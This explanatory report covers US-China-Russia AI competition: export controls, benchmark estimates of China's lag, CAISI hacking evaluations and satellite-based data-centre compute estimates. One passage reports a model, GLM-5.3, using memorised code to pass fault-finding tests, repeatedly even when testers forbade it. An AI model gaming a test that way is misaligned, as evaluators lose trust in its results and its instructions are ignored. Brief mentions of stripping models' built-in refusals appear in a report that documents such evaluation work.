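# AI competition between the United States, China and Russia, and what each can see of the others' programmes

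## The three competitors and what outsiders want to know

The United States, China and Russia compete to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies and armed forces. The United States and China are far ahead of other countries. Russia's effort is much smaller and draws attention mainly because of the war in Ukraine. None of the three lets the others inspect its programme, so each judges its rivals mostly from outside. Analysts test the models a rival's companies publish, photograph data centres from orbit, estimate chip deliveries, read procurement notices and intercept communications.

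Those judgements matter because politicians cite a rival's progress when they argue about how fast to build AI and how much to regulate it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI and gives this as a reason to cut regulation. It also recommends that the intelligence agencies gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, together with bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models for the government.

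### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. To train one, a developer runs software on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The software adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, until the model does well at predicting text and solving set problems. The developer then runs the model by applying the finished parameters to each new request. Answering one request takes very little computing power, but serving a whole country's firms and ministries takes a great deal. A state with few chips might manage to train one excellent model and still be unable to use it widely.

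Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak processing speed of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. For example, 10,000 chips that each have 60 percent of that speed count as 6,000 H100e.

Most leading chips depend on American technology, and Washington has used this to hold China back through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making machines or related services abroad. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described the main steps in his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC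 and blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and more chip-making tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. Huawei has since tried to make up for weaker individual chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. A count in H100e leaves out that engineering, as well as memory and software.

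An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, test and run it. Many Chinese laboratories release their models this way. Most top American models run only on servers that their owners control, and customers pay for access. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison is a bit generous, as Edelman went on to explain, because some developers publish the parameters but not the training data. An analyst who downloads such a model can measure what it does but may still not know how many chips were used to train it.

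### How the three programmes work

Private laboratories lead AI development in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others decide what to build, and investors and the big technology companies pay for it. In April 2026 Chan put the combined spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for that year at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years.

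The American state is both a customer and a regulator of AI companies, and the two roles can conflict. The Cipher Brief (2026), a national-security news site, described the clearest case, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks, and it held a $200 million Defense Department contract from July 2025. It then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

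The United States' declared aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase the White House quoted from President Trump. According to the full *AI Action Plan*, the winner of the race stands to gain economic and "military" benefits, but the government's public web page for the plan used the softer word "security" instead of "military".

China's leading AI developers are also mostly private companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but they work under state plans. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Council still gave companies the main say over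 technical routes and product standards, under a principle it called "market-dominant", and kept guidance, support and regulation for the government.

Later documents put more stress on using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), known in English as "AI Plus", sets a target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The legislature then passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which promises "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa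 counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. In 2017 the State Council asked for regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI to move quickly into command decisions, war simulation and equipment. The Cipher Brief overstated the difference between the two countries when it concluded that China could put its technology sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". The Pentagon signed its contract with Anthropic, and later blacklisted the company, without a new law. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, told DigiChina that Beijing constantly worries about the disconnect between state-funded researchers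 and the companies that could exploit their discoveries, and that the disconnect is getting worse. If research is hard to transfer to companies, the claim that technology moves smoothly from companies to the army also needs evidence.

Russia's AI effort depends on a few organisations. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, and the search company Yandex build the best-known Russian language models, and arms manufacturers work on AI for drones and other weapons. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The national strategy he approved in October 2019 and revised in 2024 is more measured. Its goals are public welfare, national security and a competitive economy, including a leading position in AI. Outsiders ask more about Russia's weapons than about its laboratories because no Russian company has published a model that competes at the frontier.

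### One race or several

American officials usually describe the contest with China as a race. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, then asked Chan and Edelman whether "race" was the right word, and both said no.

Chan objects that the American and Chinese goals differ. The American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. Chinese policymakers, on his account, want AI inside factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and care less about who builds the most capable system first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case in its title. In his testimony, Chan listed the separate contests: getting more out of limited compute, winning users at home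 and abroad, and putting AI into robots and vehicles, alongside a drive for self-sufficiency in chips. He also gave some evidence of results. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, and the Chinese firm Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

This disagreement affects how much a lead in the best model matters. If there is a single finish line, a lead of a few months could decide the competition. If the winner is whoever spreads AI through an economy, those months matter much less, and outsiders need to track how widely AI is used as well as how good the best models are.

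Edelman complained that Americans use the race to justify policies they already favour, though he also thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to commercial motives. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won lucrative government contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies' warnings about China could still be true, but their commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from independent sources.

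One can also accept that China has different goals and still call the contest a race. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) argues that Beijing is competing to scale its technology cheaply, so that the AI of the future runs on Chinese foundations, and that the United States could lose on those terms. Chorzempa found the two governments' plans strikingly similar. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the safety risks. US intelligence agencies said in their March 2026 threat assessment that Beijing aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief.

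A harder problem for the Brookings view is that, from outside, a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips looks much like one that prefers small, cheap models. Chan himself said that Chinese laboratories make efficiency central "largely out of necessity", since they can't get the chips or the capital that their American rivals have. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the DigiChina forum that the new five-year plan includes a call to "explore" its development. The Brookings argument therefore describes well what China does under present limits, but it is a much weaker forecast of what China would do with ten times the compute.

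### Four questions for an observer

People arguing about who is ahead often conflate a country's inputs, the capability of its models, its military use of AI, and its government's intentions.

The inputs to AI are chips, electric power and people, and they leave the most traces. The largest data centres draw as much power as a city and show up in satellite images. Chips pass through factories and customs posts, companies report what they spend, and researchers sign their papers. These traces show capacity, which may sit idle. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that Chinese local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard for demand.

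Capability means what a country's best models can do. Anyone can test a published model, but a laboratory that publishes nothing gives outsiders almost no evidence of what its models can do. Estimates of how far China trails the United States range from three to 18 months.

Military use is a separate matter. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. Chatbot tests don't measure any of these things. Tenders, exercises and the wreckage of weapons provide some evidence, but it is incomplete and arrives late.

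Intention covers what a government means to do with AI, including how it would behave if it got ahead. Outsiders have plenty of text to read about this but very little proof. They also can't discount every government plan by the same amount. Murphy described the new five-year plan as "long on aspirations and short on specifics", but Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in the same forum that China has tended to deliver more than its clean-energy plans promised, and that it added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in five years.

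What analysts can see also depends on which country they work in. American analysts can download and examine many of China's best models, but they have to estimate how many chips China has. Chinese analysts can read the accounts of listed American companies, but they have no access to the parameters of the top American models.

### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's long-range missiles with some confidence. Silos are large and fixed, and a new missile needs flight tests before anyone can rely on it. The arms-control agreements of 1972 therefore depended on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, used without the observed state's cooperation.

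Outsiders can observe much less of an AI programme than of a nuclear arsenal, because software is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so it makes no sense to count models the way one counts warheads.

The same chips also serve civil and military work. A data centre can train a shopping assistant one week and sort drone footage the next, in the same building and with the same power draw. Models can move between civil and military use just as easily. The Chinese military has brought DeepSeek into its efforts to modernise its healthcare system, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited in The Cipher Brief.

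Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models outsiders cannot examine, and that the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Chinese observers have the same difficulty with American laboratories, which use new models internally before release. Secrecy is less of a disadvantage for an AI developer than for a missile designer, because a missile that has never flown is of doubtful value to its owner, while developers can use an unpublished model to write code from the day training ends.

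Hardware is the part of an AI programme that remains hard to hide, because frontier training still needs many chips and a lot of electricity. This is why outside analysts so often start from these inputs and try to infer the rest.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of published models | Capability | Unpublished models |
| Satellite images | Inputs: buildings and power | Which chips are inside, and their use |
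| Chip counts | Inputs: compute | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Papers, tenders, company disclosures | Inputs, military use, stated intention | Whether plans and purchases led to working systems |
| Recovered weapons | Military use | Systems still in development |
| Intelligence reports | All four, intention above all | How good the hidden sources are |
| Verification studies | Inputs: whether a state could hide a facility | What a state would do in practice |
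| Race models and war games | How fear of a rival might change intentions | What the rival is in fact doing |
| Decisions of companies and governments | Intention, as conduct reveals it | Which of several motives drove a decision |

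## Testing the models that are published

American testers measure an open-weight Chinese model by loading it onto rented chips and running it on a benchmark, a standard set of problems with known answers. The result is the percentage it gets right, but people arguing about policy usually want to know how many months China is behind. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the host cites David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

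### From scores to months

No single benchmark works for long. Once every good model gets nearly everything right, testers can no longer use it to tell them apart, a problem they call saturation. On a much harder benchmark, older models all score close to zero. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ECI to its expected score on that benchmark, so models released several years apart can be placed on the same scale. The scale's numbers are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

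To find the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on that day and looks for the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The gap is the time between the two dates.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and it has an ECI of 145.05. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.03 in the spring of that year, a little below Kimi's level. OpenAI then released o3 on 16 April 2025, with 146.76, and from that day the leading American model was clearly better. There are 204 days between 16 April and 6 November, so the gap was 6.7 months. (Two Alibaba models had slightly higher scores than Kimi, at about 145.3, but they give the same answer for that day.)

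The lag can also be estimated by dividing the difference in points by the rate of progress. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. On 6 November the best American model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.34, which was 5.29 points above Kimi K2 Thinking. That gives a lag of 4.2 months.

The same scores give a gap of 6.7 months or 4.2 months because progress is uneven. Between o3 in April and GPT-5 Pro in October, the American frontier rose at about half its average rate, so each point took longer than the average used in the conversion. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.80 to 146.99, and at the average rate that range equals more than three months of progress.

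Between 2023 and late 2025, the gap averaged seven months by Epoch's date method and ranged from four to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so an estimate from the week of a big Chinese release will be lower than one from the week before.

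### What CAISI found

The most detailed tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *AI Action Plan* directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, as NIST noted when it announced an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) were tested on 19 benchmarks and performed worse than the best American models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time.

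In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to turn each model's test results into one number. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

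DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and so put the gap at about eight months.

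In DeepSeek's own technical report, by contrast, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which the model must rewrite a working program in another language.

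CAISI is part of a government that wants to lead in AI, and outsiders cannot check a benchmark it keeps secret. But it also published results that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price.

The next Chinese leader was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it lower. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes the gap about six months overall and four months in hacking. CAISI's scores, in percent, show where the difference lies:

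| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench: build attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
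| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

Some of the apparent fall in China's lag, from eight months to six, may come from a change in CAISI's tests. In May CAISI gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the total weight, and DeepSeek did badly on it. The July results include no abstract-reasoning tests.

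Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and CAISI tested it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later and covered only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points probably don't mean much. The most severe kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 managed this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models managed it on 20 on average.

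The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from first entry to final goal. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the route. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the route in one attempt out of ten, while the most reliable released models did so in six or seven.

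The two institutes did not use these results to estimate an overall gap in months. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone.

### Why the estimates disagree

Others who assessed Kimi K3 that July concluded that China had caught up. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite index, placed it third in the world behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi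 K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

The ranking is compatible with the poor hacking results, because Artificial Analysis and the two institutes measured different things. Kimi K3 was weak at hacking but strong at building web pages and writing code that makes chips run faster. Third place is also a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, since it depends on how many American companies have released models recently. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September, so its scores from before and after are not comparable.

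How far behind a model appears depends a lot on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the top American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries.

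An obvious explanation is that developers train on the public questions, by accident or on purpose. The security company Irregular found direct evidence of something similar when it tested Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3. Irregular planted faults in open-source software and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, the model repeatedly did this even though Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. Training on test material therefore inflates scores in both countries, and it changes the measured gap only if one side does more of it.

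A test by the Israeli firm A Security is evidence that fresh tests don't always favour the American models. The firm built new web applications with hidden faults, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, found 93 percent and 86 percent of the faults. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five American models, also found 86 percent. The test included no Anthropic model, and each application had only 14 faults, so a single fault is worth seven percentage points.

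Saturation hides differences as well. GLM-5.2 is less than two points behind GPT-5.5 on the OTIS-AIME mathematics problems and more than 36 points behind on PortBench. Someone who averages many mathematics benchmarks will conclude that China and the United States are level. Analysts can't solve this by keeping one good set of tests, because every benchmark suits the models of its own time, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Analysts who replace the tests face the same problem that CAISI's changed weights create.

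The smallest gaps reported in the news are given as percentages. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the American lead at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind that figure, which were 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's on a benchmark called LiveBench. Bloomberg's July figure was 6 percent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Stanford University put the lead at 2.7 percent in March.

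These numbers are consistent with a gap of seven months. In the ECI example above, Kimi K2 Thinking was 3.5 percent below GPT-5 Pro, and the gap in time was between four and seven months. The percentage also depends on where the scale's zero is. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, Kimi would be 10.5 percent behind, though the models would be the same. LiveBench does have a natural zero, but a given percentage can still represent two months of progress or ten, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising.

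Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do on each problem. CAISI sets the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed the equivalent of a million tokens for each PortBench task and half a million for SWE-bench. A limit in dollars would let cheap models, including many Chinese ones, work for longer. Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with one that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

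Some of the lower estimates compare open models with closed ones, each using its own measure. Epoch AI found in May that the gap had averaged four months and eight ECI points since January 2026. At 15 points a year, eight points would be more than six months, so the choice of method matters here too. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

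The estimates from November 2026 are mostly higher. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, though his figure covers only hacking. 80,000 Hours estimated a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. The highest estimate, up to nine months, came from Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cited scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a difference of 28 percent, whereas Bloomberg had reported 3 percent less than two months earlier.

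Private tests and tests on which models can still improve measurably deserve more weight than public, nearly saturated ones. On that basis, the best Chinese models have been roughly six to eight months behind in general ability during 2026, and closer on some tasks. The evidence for a gap of a few weeks depends on particular rankings in particular weeks. It is harder to tell whether the gap is shrinking. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that UK AISI estimated open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch's longer record looks steadier, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is one possible cause. Qian observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans have gone on believing China is about to catch up, although China has consistently been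 behind on the ECI.

### What published models leave out

Benchmark scores do not show how much hardware a model needs. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running the model uses 64 or more AI chips. Mozilla called this "open but not runnable" for most people who download the files. In Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points lower than the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. A Chinese ministry short of chips might have to use a much weaker model than the one foreign testers rank.

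In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models. Developers evidently accepted a lag of some months if the price was low enough. But much of that traffic may run on servers outside China, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese data centres could handle.

These tests are an even less direct measure of military ability. The hacking tests come nearest, but a real network would be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, no penalty for triggering an alarm, and a route that its designers put there on purpose. But an army could get more out of the same model than CAISI did, because CAISI used a simple, standard program to let the models act and did not test versions with their built-in refusals removed. A military user with the weights can remove the refusals,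 retrain the model on secret data and build better software around it, and outsiders would have no copy of the result to test.

The biggest omission is models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. CAISI tested it and included the scores in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of the released American models in that comparison, scored 40.7 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. A Chinese analyst with access only to released models would have measured an American lead of 19.3 points, when the real lead was at least 35.8. The effect varies by task. Mythos Preview was barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench and behind it on the hacking puzzles.

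Published models therefore give only a lower bound on what a country's best models can do. In this case outsiders knew about the better model because Anthropic announced it, and they know its scores because CAISI had access. CAISI also tested the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Chinese testers have no such arrangement with American companies, and CAISI has no such access to Chinese laboratories' unreleased models. Chinese companies also keep the weights of some models private. Alibaba, for instance, offered Qwen3-Max to customers in 2025 without releasing its weights.

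A lower bound on each country's capabilities doesn't give a lower bound on the gap between them. If American companies used a new model internally for five months before releasing it and Chinese companies waited one month, a measured gap of seven months would mean a true gap of 11. If the delays were reversed, the true gap would be three months. Testers can measure the gap between published models, but they can't work out either delay.

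## Watching data centres from satellites

Satellites can photograph the data centre where a company trained a model, including the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, even if the company keeps the model private. Satellite operators sell these pictures to anyone. Epoch AI, the institute behind the ECI, also runs a public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how its analysts use such pictures to estimate the chips inside.

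### From a picture to a chip count

Epoch usually hears of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, and sometimes knows only the city or county. Its analysts then search satellite images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county until they found a large patch of newly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so the analysts check for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

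This kind of search misses obscure sites. Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the database covered only 13 large American sites, with about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The figure for 3 December 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch estimates the world total used in that calculation from chip sales.

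Once they have found a site, the analysts date its construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free and frequent pictures in which each pixel covers about ten metres, enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans takes commercial pictures with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. When Epoch has only a few of those for a site, it can date an event only to the interval between two pictures. Servers are installed indoors, so Epoch often assumes that installation takes three months.

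Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate a data centre's power use from the size of its cooling system. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's floor space and the number and diameter of its fans predict how much heat it can remove. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to about 212 MW.

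From there Epoch works out the IT power, meaning the electrical power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

Manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch has not seen errors that large. When it compared the model's results with other figures, such as estimates based on a known number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of the same figures. Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 100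 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook the machines at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which need a different formula. The model does not work on Amazon's standard data centre design, which can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

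Epoch calculates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs. That power is higher than the chip's own rating because the rest of the server and the network also draw power, so for most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch multiplies the rating by 1.74. A site with 100 MW of IT power and such chips rated at 1,000 watts would hold about 57,000 of them.

Satellite pictures don't show which chips a data centre uses. Epoch AI sometimes learns the type from the owner, but usually infers it from estimates of which chips the owner has bought, and assumes that they go into service one quarter after the sale. This guess can affect the estimate of a data centre's computing power more than all the measurements do. Epoch puts Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei at 169 MW, almost the same as Huawei's at Horinger, but estimates its computing power at only 32,000 H100e, against 81,000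 for Huawei's. The difference comes from the assumption that Alibaba uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export controls.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China where several companies are building large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a dated record of the site, with the evidence for treating each building as operational:

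| Date | What the pictures showed | Estimated compute and IT power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing in three zones, after an official ceremony | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with coloured smears on some cooling fans | 19,000 H100e, 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Water vapour over some of Building 1's cooling towers; no vapour at Building 4, and a crane above it | 19,000 H100e, 42 MW |
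| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 complete, with smears on some fans and cars parked in front | 41,000 H100e, 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 complete, with smears on some fans | 81,000 H100e, 170 MW |

The coloured smears appear because many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan blade is in a different place in each colour. Vapour is also good evidence, because it means a tower is getting rid of heat. The parked cars are much weaker evidence, because builders and electricians also drive to the site.

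The estimate depends heavily on when the pictures were taken. It almost doubled between the pictures of May and August 2026, when Building 5 came into service, so an analyst without the August picture would have reported about half the compute.

None of these signs shows how full a building is. Epoch therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, but Huawei's share could be quite different. The three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full and about 53,000 if half were.

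Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch's work on the site, gives the figures behind the estimate. The cooling equipment of four buildings, one of them not yet running, came to 286 MW. Multiplied by 76 percent, that is 217 MW, almost exactly the IT power that Epoch expects once the fourth building opens. Epoch compared the cooling figure with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and of the backup generators (230 MW). Both are reasonably close, which supports the estimate of the site's power, but they are not evidence about the chips or the empty racks.

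Epoch estimates that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76 percent of an H100's speed, so the 910Cs alone are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

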